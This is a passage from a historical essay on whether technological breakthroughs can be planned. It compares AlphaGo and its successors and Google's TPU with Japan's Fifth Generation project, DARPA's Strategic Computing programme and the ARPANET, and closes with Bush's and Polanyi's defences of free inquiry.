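and DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gave them equal weight. If the value network estimated 0.4 and the quick game ended in a loss, V would be 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. The search then added this result to the averages of all the moves that had led there. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often, because a rarely tried move can have a high average by luck.

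### What each part added

DeepMind ran a tournament with five seconds per move, and AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When AlphaGo gave its opponents four free stones at the start, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

The researchers also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. On the scale they used, a player rated 230 points above its opponent should win 79% of the time.

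| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo, one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without simulated games | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest rival | 1,929 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Search with simulated games only | 1,457 |

Using only simulated games, AlphaGo was much weaker than Crazy Stone, partly because its simulations relied on less handwritten Go knowledge. Adding the policy network raised its rating by almost 1,000 points, and this version, which had no value network, won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone. A network that imitated people, combined with a familiar search method, was therefore enough to beat every existing program. The value network added another 474 rating points. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that people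 had believed such a network was impossible.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal games, but Fan won two of the five informal games they also played with less thinking time. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. The match was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

For the match against Lee, DeepMind used larger networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played with its search running. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the professional commentators, but it helped win the game. The policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

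The formula helps to explain how a search guided by human habits could find such a move. With c at 5, the bonus for an untried move of that probability is 0.0005 times the square root of the total number of tries. That is only 0.05 after 10,000 tries, but 0.5 after a million, by which time the bonuses of the popular moves have shrunk. The search therefore eventually tries the unlikely move, and keeps returning to it if the results are good. Lee won the fourth game with a move that, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, was just as improbable.

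### From GPUs to Google's own chips

Training the original policy network took 50 GPUs about three weeks. Self-play took them another day and the value network another week, for a total of about 1,450 GPU-days. That total leaves out failed experiments and generating the 30 million games used to train the value network. At 3 to 5 milliseconds a move, playing those games would have taken 50 GPUs roughly three to five days.

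A university group could have developed AlphaGo's ideas more easily than it could have obtained the machines. Shortly before DeepMind published its work, Tian and Zhu trained a move-predicting network on four GPUs in one computer (*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, 2015). AlphaGo's training would have taken about a year on that equipment.

AlphaGo needed less hardware to play than to train. The single-machine version used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, while the version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The larger version won only 77% of its games against the smaller one, despite having more than twenty times the hardware. Rival programs had no trained networks to run on a GPU, but even with a single GPU and two seconds per move, AlphaGo had a higher rating than Crazy Stone had with five seconds. The extra hardware used in matches therefore explains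 little of AlphaGo's lead.

Against Lee, AlphaGo ran its networks on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Google had considered special chips since 2006, but its data centres had spare capacity that cost almost nothing to use. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's 2013 projection that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google started an urgent project to build a chip with ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money, and had it working in data centres 15 months later.

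Google designed the TPU to run trained networks and kept buying GPUs to train them. The TPU's main part was a grid of 65,536 (256 × 256) multiply-add units. Each unit could do 700 million multiply-adds a second, so the whole grid could do about 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiply-add as two operations. The engineers could fit in so many units because they used 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough for running a trained network and take far less energy and space to multiply. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip.

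The chip ran Google's networks on average 15 to 30 times faster than a CPU or GPU of the same period (the GPU was an Nvidia K80), and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt at full speed. Jouppi and colleagues left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chip because its memory lacked the error protection that Google required, so the advantage over the best GPU on sale was smaller. They reported no prices, so it is hard to tell whether Google reached its tenfold target, but it probably did, judging by the speed and power figures.

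The TPU fits the definition of a planned breakthrough well: Google decided what it wanted, set up a project and got the chip. It had good reason to expect success because it knew which calculation the chip had to do, and GPUs had already shown that parallel hardware suited it. The design also drew on older academic work, including a method from around 1980 for passing numbers directly between neighbouring units. AlphaGo was one of the six programs Google used to test the chip, but it had nothing to do with the decision to build it. Networks of AlphaGo's type made up 5% of the TPUs' work in July 2016.

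### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind removed much of what had gone into AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. Its only inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer played simulated games to the end.

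AlphaGo Zero used its search as a teacher. The network began with random weights and played itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The share of simulations that each move received was usually a better guide than the network's own first guess. If the network gave a move a 30% chance and the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the training program pushed the network's figure towards 75%. It also pushed the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual winner. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and so on. The training program minimised

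loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

where z is the game's result, v the network's prediction of it, π the search's share for each move and p the network's probability for that move.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee. After three days it won all 100 games against that version, running on four TPUs while the older version used 48. Training took much more computation than playing a match. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If the games averaged 150 moves, more than 1,100 searches had to be running at the same time.

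DeepMind changed several things at once, so the 100–0 result alone doesn't show that human knowledge had held AlphaGo back. Adopting a newer network design from image recognition added about 600 rating points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for judging the effect of human knowledge, because it used the new design and training method but started from human games and kept the handmade inputs and simulated games.

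| Version | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play with the new method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

Master was 1,119 Elo points stronger than the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger. Dropping human knowledge can therefore explain at most the remaining 327 points, just under a quarter of the gain, and perhaps less, since Master and AlphaGo Zero may have had different amounts of training. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, so human games were unnecessary and may have been a slight handicap. DeepMind also trained a copy of the new network only on human moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network, which was nevertheless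 beating it within a day of training.

The program still had the rules of Go built in, could simulate any move perfectly, and used the fact that a rotated board is equivalent to the original. These are large advantages that few practical problems offer.

AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, relying on its network to choose which ones to examine. Playing the training games during those four hours used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, or about 20,000 chip-hours. These chips suited the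 work because playing games, like answering voice searches, means running a network over and over.

Researchers outside DeepMind soon needed much less hardware. The open Go program KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

### A directed project in a patient company

When DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, they announced that they wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people in every area. They had trouble paying for it. *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel got nearly half the company for $2.3 million, and that the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, grew tired of repeatedly proving the company's worth to investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million.

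According to another essay, Huxiu's *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026), Google promised DeepMind money and long-term patience, and let projects ignore profit for the time being. Baird's essay on philosophy and AI, which Huxiu published in Chinese (2026), mentions that DeepMind set a condition barring military use of its work. These accounts appeared long after the sale, and none of them suggests that Google asked for a Go program.

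The researchers chose Go themselves. David Silver had worked on computer Go as a student, and he and Hassabis called the game "an irresistible challenge". Once DeepMind took it up, it had the specific goal of beating the best human players. DeepMind announced the match against Lee in January 2016, six weeks before the first game, so a failure would have been very public.

Whether AlphaGo counts as blue-sky research depends on whom one treats as the funder. Google required no product and did not choose the problem, so from its side the project looks like blue-sky funding. But DeepMind's managers assigned staff and computers to a goal they had set in advance, which makes it directed research. AlphaGo also meets the definition of a planned breakthrough, because the project was set up to beat the best players and did so.

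Most of AlphaGo's components came from research done under looser terms, and DeepMind hired several people who had worked on them. Silver had helped bring learned values into the MoGo program. Aja Huang, who designed much of the search, had published with Rémi Coulom on simulated games. Thore Graepel had worked in 2006 on predicting experts' moves. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, had trained a neural network in 2008 to imitate Go experts, and he contributed to AlphaGo from Google's California headquarters. These researchers brought years of practical experience to the project, including knowledge of what had failed.

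*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces the ideas back to the late 1990s, when researchers had already used a neural network to narrow down the choice of Go moves and trained Go programs by self-play. But before AlphaGo, nobody had built anything close to its scale, and most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon.

DeepMind's money and organisation probably brought the result forward, though it is hard to judge by how much. Experts had predicted that it would take at least another ten years, but they were extrapolating from programs without deep networks. Tian and Zhu were already training such networks, and DeepMind's tests showed that a standard search with one added would beat every older program. Without DeepMind, others might have reached professional level within a few years.

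### What AlphaGo led to

In March 2026, ten years after the Lee match, Hassabis's essay *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) credited AlphaGo with opening the modern era of AI. He was DeepMind's chief executive at the time (Bonk, 2026). The essay mixes programs that use AlphaGo's methods with others from the same company.

| System | Task | What it took from AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | Nearly the whole algorithm of AlphaGo Zero |
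| MuZero | Board games and Atari games, without being given the rules | The same approach, plus a learned model of the game |
| AlphaTensor and AlphaDev | Finding faster ways to multiply matrices and sort data | The same approach, adapted to each problem |
| AlphaProof | Proving formal mathematical statements | AlphaZero's learning and search, joined to a language model |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Leadership, money and confidence |
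| AlphaEvolve | Improving computer code | The general idea of searching many options |

Hassabis calls AlphaProof "the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture", which is a reasonable description among the scientific programs, though AlphaZero is closer. A computer can reliably check a formal proof, so AlphaProof gets a clear result for each attempt, much as AlphaGo did at the end of each game. Together with another system, AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

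AlphaFold 2 has done much more for science. More than three million researchers use its database of protein structures, and it brought Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already worked out, and unlike AlphaGo it did not play against itself or search a tree of moves. Dean does not think AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve inherited ideas from AlphaGo. Straight after describing AlphaFold, Hassabis writes that since AlphaGo's win his company has applied its "groundbreaking approach to many other areas", where "other" implies that AlphaFold used it too. AlphaGo's influence on AlphaFold was instead that the Lee match persuaded Hassabis the company was ready to work on science, and perhaps made that work easier to fund.

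Hassabis's essay uses the idea of descent from AlphaGo loosely. He says that AlphaEvolve had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, but he doesn't mention AlphaTensor, which had earlier used AlphaGo's approach to find new methods for the same problem. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo has a shorter and more defensible list of successors: AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaDev.

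His claim that DeepMind pioneered combining neural networks, search and reinforcement learning also needs qualifying. TD-Gammon had combined neural networks with reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. DeepMind was the first to combine deep networks with tree search well enough to beat a Go champion.

AlphaGo's direct descendants have so far brought mostly modest practical gains. According to Dean, MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4% and the use of memory on chips by a similar amount. He says more specialised versions gained 5% to 30% on their tasks. Go programming did go through a paradigm shift, since new programs now start from neural networks and self-play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong. In computing as a whole, the larger change was the move to neural networks on parallel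 chips, which had begun with AlexNet four years before the Lee match. Language models then developed largely separately, although their developers have since taken up reinforcement learning, and Hassabis says Google's latest Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's techniques.

DeepMind had foreseen the main result because it was the goal. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis also hoped that their general methods might one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". DeepMind did turn to science and medicine, but its most important contribution there came from a different method. AlphaGo's own methods later proved useful for faster sorting, video compression and mathematical proofs, which Silver and Hassabis had not mentioned.

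## Planned attempts: the Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and the ARPANET

AlphaGo's makers set their goal in advance and reached it, but other people had already invented most of the parts. Governments have tried to plan larger advances in computing with less to build on. In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each set out to build, within about ten years, machines that could reason, but both missed their main goals. ARPA's 1968 plan for a network of distant computers succeeded, and the network linked four sites eighteen months after the plan was approved.

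### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The name implied a step beyond four earlier generations of computers, which engineers distinguished mainly by their electronics, from vacuum tubes to dense chips. John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people thought Japan had relied too much on imported science. He saw the project as one attempt to break the habit of copying.

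According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the Fifth Generation project received ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, whom Japanese computer makers lent to a new research institute, ICOT. Several hundred more people worked on the project inside the companies.

ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the aim as developing new technology for "knowledge information processing", meaning computers that draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. ICOT planned the work in three stages and settled the details of each stage at the end of the one before, but it did not reconsider the project's foundation, which was logic programming on many processors at once.

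A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by deduction. Suppose a program states that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent. It also has a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Asked for Carol's grandparent, the computer finds that Carol's parent is Bob and Bob's parent is Ann, so it answers Ann. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, and each use of a rule counts as roughly one inference.

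Logic programming looked well suited to parallel machines. When several rules might answer a question, different processors can try them at the same time. But the work on one processor often depends on results from another, and Prolog, the best-known logic language, had no good way to coordinate them. ICOT's researchers therefore designed a new language, KL1, in which a program commits to one rule whose conditions hold and drops the alternatives. This made parallel programs manageable, but KL1 lacked Prolog's automatic search through every possibility, so programmers who wanted that search had to write it themselves.

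ICOT built most of what it had promised. It made inference machines with a single processor, then parallel ones with about 1,000 processors in total, and an operating system that moved work from busy processors to idle ones. It also wrote a theorem prover and programs for legal reasoning and genetics. Many of these problems had an irregular structure that made them hard to divide among processors, but ICOT reported solving them several dozen to several hundred times faster than on one processor.

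*The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) evaluated the results. Edward Feigenbaum had co-written the 1983 book, reviewed by McCarthy, that presented the project as a challenge to the world. The machines reached 150 million logical inferences a second, within the planned range, but Feigenbaum noted that the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The manufacturers became disenchanted because their customers saw no steady supply of useful programs and the programming language was outside the mainstream.

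Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report from June 1992, when the Japanese government was giving away the project's software. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, said critics had once called it too reckless and now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals". The reporter thought ICOT's path had seemed wise in 1982 but that the industry had since taken a different direction.

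The computer industry had moved towards ordinary microprocessors. From the mid-1980s the fastest of these gained roughly 50% in speed a year, or nearly 60-fold over ten years. Waiting a decade would therefore have delivered much of the speed that ICOT got from parallelism, on machines that customers were buying anyway. The comparison is rough, since ICOT's own processors also improved. But a special machine has to keep its lead long enough for people to write software for it, and ICOT had nothing like the games market that paid for each new GPU. Its successor project effectively turned to ordinary machines. *Research Results of Follow-on Project* begins its list of systems with KLIC, which ran KL1 on ordinary Unix computers.

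Some specialists thought better of the project than the newspapers did. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a uniform framework for designing both machines and software. Bibel worked on automated reasoning, so he was a sympathetic judge. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning its most valuable part, because it brought Japan's experts together to agree on a direction. That was a real benefit, but Japan's computer makers did not want to follow the direction the experts chose.

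Whether the Fifth Generation project failed depends partly on the goal it is judged by. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018), a retrospective by one of the project's researchers, describes the technical goal as developing parallel inference technologies, and ICOT did that. But the project did not produce a lasting change in how people used computers, which was the reason for funding it.

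### Strategic Computing: the plan

News of the Japanese project helped DARPA get money from Congress for its own programme. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, believed that chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress and would achieve more if researchers developed them together. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the idea. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Kahn thought it foolish to name end products when the research was so uncertain. Cooper also knew it was uncertain, but he thought a bigger budget required specific promises.

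DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, proposed three military applications. The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force a "pilot's associate" that handled routine work and gave advice in the cockpit, and the navy a battle management system that forecast events and suggested courses of action. Below these, the plan placed vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, followed by new computer designs, chips, and finally shared equipment and services. DARPA expected the applications to "pull" the development of everything below them, because the vehicle would need vision, vision would need faster computers, and faster computers would need better chips.

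Under the plan, a vision system was to recognise simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks with a map by 1988, and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. The vehicle was to drive itself at up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional computers managed. The computers also had to fit into no more than 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. One laboratory robot of the day needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved down a corridor.

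DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. By the time the program ended in 1993, it had spent $1,000,417,775.68, a total that the historian Alex Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's history of the program, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before they had finished, and they never got complete access to its files. They had little reason to flatter the agency, though they credit it with a good deal.

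### What Strategic Computing met and missed

| Part of the programme | What DARPA planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | Cross-country travel and reconnaissance at up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 road test; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Several expert systems working together in the cockpit | Some useful components, then cancellation |
| Battle management | Forecasts, options and plans for commanders at sea | Two expert systems that the navy used |
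| Speech | 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992 | Met or exceeded the goals |
| Natural language | Conversation about plans and understanding of text by 1993 | Met or exceeded the goals |
| Expert systems | General-purpose tools handling 30,000 rules | Useful in particular tasks, but no general-purpose tool |

The timetable interfered with research on the land vehicle. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After they objected, he accepted a compromise that they still found too hard. The aerospace company Martin Marietta got the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984, but some of the researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software didn't get their contracts until a year later. By then Martin Marietta had given its first public demonstration,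 which DARPA had added to the schedule.

At the May 1985 demonstration, the vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a walking pace. Martin's engineers then found that the vision system behaved differently from day to day. Low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the road, tree shadows looked like edges, and dirt on the tarmac looked like the shoulder. One program worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves. The engineers had little time to investigate, because the next demonstration was always a few months away.

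In November 1987 the vehicle reached 20 km/h and steered around plastic dustbins. The next day a review panel visited, and Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the project as "too much demo-driven". He thought Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next test. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the project the following April. The army had shown little interest in it, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target.

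### ALVINN and other results outside the plan

While Martin prepared its demonstrations, Carnegie Mellon was testing its own vehicle, a converted van called Navlab. One program that drove it was ALVINN, a neural network by the doctoral student Dean Pomerleau. The 1983 plan did not rely on neural networks, and Roland and Shiman write that Strategic Computing "discounted" them. The programme nevertheless helped to pay for ALVINN. Pomerleau (1989) acknowledges support from the Strategic Computing Initiative through a contract called "Road Following", and from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and another DARPA contract.

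ALVINN took in a camera image of 30 × 32 points, a laser range image of 8 × 32, and one signal for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of them for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 36,600 weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Pomerleau trained it by back-propagation on 1,200 artificial road images. ALVINN then steered Navlab along 400 metres of wooded path in sunny weather at half a metre a second.

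Carnegie Mellon's conventional program had driven the same route twice as fast, though on a more powerful computer. Pomerleau's stronger result was the shorter development time. Once he had a program to draw the artificial roads, training took half an hour, while the conventional approach had needed months of adjustment to perform about as well.

Strategic Computing supplied ALVINN with hardware as well as money. ALVINN was trained on Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed under the programme. Warp's processors passed numbers directly to their neighbours, as the units in Google's TPU later did. DARPA's managers had wanted Warp for the land vehicle's image processing.

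Other useful results also fell outside the three promised applications. DARPA expanded MOSIS, an existing service that let university researchers send in chip designs and get back working chips. A scheduling program called DART helped with military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Roland and Shiman some people thought it had justified all the programme's spending on AI. DARPA also supported parallel computers such as Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, which worked but was very hard to program. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. By then DARPA had quietly replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "high performance computing", meaning very fast calculation, and Congress never asked for an accounting.

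The largest omission was networking. In its 1983 plan, DARPA called better network connections among participants the most important part of the shared infrastructure, but it left networking research out of the programme until the late 1980s. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what the money might have done for networking.

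Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", because the parts never came together as a system. They contrast it with the Apollo spacecraft, whose engineers could combine millions of parts on a schedule because the components were "in hand or within reach". DARPA had to schedule when to join components that nobody had invented yet. They argue that an agency doing this kind of research should develop a broad range of capabilities and let others integrate them.

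### The ARPANET

DARPA had already planned one large system successfully, the ARPANET, which Kahn had helped to design. Robert Taylor, who became director of the agency's computing office in 1966, had three terminals for three distant time-sharing systems, each with its own commands. He wanted one network that would let researchers use any of the computers ARPA paid for, and obtained about $1 million to start. He recruited Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run the project. In 1965 Roberts and Thomas Marill had connected the laboratory's TX-2 computer to the Q-32 in Santa Monica. The two machines could exchange data, but an ordinary telephone connection was slow and poorly suited to the job.

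A telephone call reserves a line for as long as it lasts, but people at terminals send a few characters and then stop to think, leaving a reserved line idle. Packet switching uses lines more efficiently by letting many users share each one. A computer cuts each message into short blocks, called packets, and labels them with their destination. A small computer at each junction stores an arriving packet, checks it for errors, sends it along a suitable line and keeps a copy until the next junction confirms receipt.

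Cutting up the message also saves time. Take a message of 8,000 bits that crosses three lines in a row, each carrying 50,000 bits a second. If each junction has to receive the entire message before passing it on, the message takes 0.16 seconds per line, or 0.48 seconds in all. If the sender cuts it into eight packets of 1,000 bits, each packet takes 0.02 seconds per line, and the first moves on while the others follow. The last one arrives after ten such steps, or 0.2 seconds. (This ignores labels, errors and the travel time of the signals.)

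Two people had worked out this method before ARPA needed it. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the US Air Force, studied how military communications could survive a nuclear attack. His simulations showed that a network with three or four links at each junction could lose many junctions and still connect most of the rest. He published a detailed design in 1964, but the telephone company AT&T opposed it and nobody built it. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, devised nearly the same method in 1965 while thinking about time-sharing, and coined the word "packet". His laboratory could afford only a small network on its own site.

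Baran's work was use-inspired because he had a specific military problem to solve, while Davies had chosen his own problem. Neither had a contract to deliver a national network, and both were free to develop the idea as they saw fit.

Roberts first proposed that the research computers do the switching themselves. Their owners objected in 1967 because switching would use scarce computing time. Wesley Clark, who had argued against time-sharing at MIT, suggested putting an identical small computer at every site to handle the traffic. That October Roberts presented his plan at a conference in Tennessee, where one of Davies's colleagues described the British work and mentioned Baran's. Roberts studied both designs and changed his own to use much faster lines.

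ARPA approved his plan in June 1968 and sent a request for bids to about 140 companies the next month. The request described how the switching computers should behave and listed the first four sites to connect. IBM declined to bid. BBN, Licklider's old firm, won the contract and started work in January 1969, using a Honeywell minicomputer that was already on the market. It delivered the first machine to the University of California, Los Angeles, around the end of August. The Stanford Research Institute received one in October, the University of California, Santa Barbara, in November and the University of Utah in December. On 29 October a student in Los Angeles tried to log in to the Stanford computer, which crashed after two letters, and succeeded about an hour later.

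The ARPANET closely fits the definition of a planned breakthrough, since ARPA named the result, set a date and got the network. Officials chose the problem, although ARPA's researchers later wrote most of the rules their computers used to communicate. Taylor and Roberts justified the network as a way of sharing computers and programs, but by 1973 electronic mail made up about three-quarters of the traffic. Kahn and Vinton Cerf then designed rules for connecting separate networks. These rules became the basis of the internet, but they were not part of the 1968 plan.

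### What each plan took as known

The obvious explanation for these outcomes is that planning works once the uncertain ideas exist and fails when planners have to guess them. To test this fairly, we should look only at what people had working, or had at least designed and simulated, when each plan was written. Treating a programme's success as proof that its ideas were ready would make the argument circular.

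| Plan | Already available | Still to be invented |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1968 | Time-sharing, leased lines and minicomputers; an experimental link between two distant computers; two detailed packet-switching designs | Reliable switching software, and rules for unlike computers to exchange data |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Prolog on single processors; small expert systems | A parallel logic language, machines with hundreds of processors, and applications that customers wanted |
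| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Expert systems for narrow tasks; slow laboratory vision; speech recognition with small vocabularies | Reliable vision outdoors, general-purpose expert systems, practical parallel computers, and a way to combine them all |

The table supports the explanation, but building the ARPANET was not routine. Nobody had run a packet network across a continent, and BBN's engineers, including Kahn, worried that heavy traffic could jam it. Tests later showed that it could, and the engineers had to change the software. But they were repairing a method they already had, whereas the vision researchers did not know what method would work.

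Judging readiness beforehand is much harder. DARPA's plan described progress in expert systems as perhaps "the most stunning" of the recent advances, but Roland and Shiman list expert systems, together with vision, as the programme's greatest disappointments, while speech and language met their targets. DARPA's planners knew the field as well as anyone and still ranked its branches wrongly. The advice to plan only when the ideas exist is therefore good but hard to follow, unless someone has already made a small version work under realistic conditions.

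The number of uncertain parts also mattered. If a system needs five inventions and each has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, but they show how a programme can succeed in many of its projects and still miss its main goal, as Strategic Computing did.

### Markets, managers and time

Market conditions are a good rival explanation for the Japanese result. ICOT met its speed target and still failed, because customers had no reason to switch from cheap general-purpose chips that were improving quickly. DARPA made a similar mistake when it bought special machines for the AI language LISP just as researchers were moving to ordinary workstations. Demand also differed among some of the American applications. The navy worked closely with the developers of its battle management system and used the results,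 while the army largely ignored its vehicle. But more interest from the army would not have enabled the vehicle to tell a shadow from the edge of a road. The ARPANET also began with reluctant users, whom ARPA could persuade because it paid for their computers.

Poor management hurt Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed. Roberts, by contrast, ran the ARPANET from its design to well after its first connections. But management cannot be the whole explanation, because Fuchi led the Fifth Generation project for ten years with steady support and still missed the larger goal.

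Lack of time is a more serious rival explanation. Martin Marietta had less than four years to work on the land vehicle, and even a perfect manager might have needed twenty. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that the bottlenecks may have been impossible to overcome in the 1980s because the time "was not yet ripe". If so, undirected research would not have produced a self-driving vehicle by 1992 either, and the failure reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the effects of planning. But longer deadlines would not have saved ICOT, since each extra year gave ordinary processors more time to catch up.

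DARPA later returned to the driverless vehicle with a different plan, offering a prize for driving a desert course without a human and leaving the method to the entrants. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about 12 kilometres. In 2005 five vehicles finished a course of 212 kilometres. Two of them came from a Carnegie Mellon team led by William "Red" Whittaker, who had worked on Navlab.

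## Whether breakthroughs can be planned: the arguments and the measured evidence

People who believe that breakthroughs can be enabled but not planned usually object to setting ambitious goals at all, and even a prize like DARPA's has a goal set in advance. Their opponents reply that much of the technology credited to free inquiry came from urgent practical needs. Both sides argue mostly from examples they have chosen, but since the 1960s several groups have tried to settle the question by counting.

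### Free inquiry

*Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), written at President Roosevelt's request, is the best-known American defence of free inquiry. Bush argued that broad scientific progress comes from "the free play of free intellects", meaning scientists who follow their curiosity on subjects they choose, and he called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". According to Stokes, he thought applied research would drive out pure research wherever the two mixed. He therefore wanted the government to pay universities for basic research and leave them in control of it. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, partly on this advice.

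Bush's wartime office had overseen the atomic bomb project, so he knew that directed research could work. But he thought it used up basic knowledge that somebody had to replenish. That is plausible, but his report did little to test it.

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, explained how thousands of scientists could choose their own problems without producing chaos. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails, because few of one person's pieces fit together. The helpers do best when they all work on the same puzzle in sight of each other, so that each piece placed shows the others what to try next. A director who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person could see. Scientists similarly decide what to try next by reading each other's results.

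His main example was relativity. In January 1945 a BBC radio panel asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Einstein could not have foreseen it when he developed the theory, because the bomb also depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that had yet to be made. Polanyi concluded: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

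The example supports only half of the conclusion. Nobody developed relativity to build a bomb, but while the two men sat in the studio, thousands of people were secretly building one, with a fixed goal and a tight schedule. Polanyi also said he was setting aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. That leaves out a great deal of computing, including IBM's machines, Unix and CUDA.

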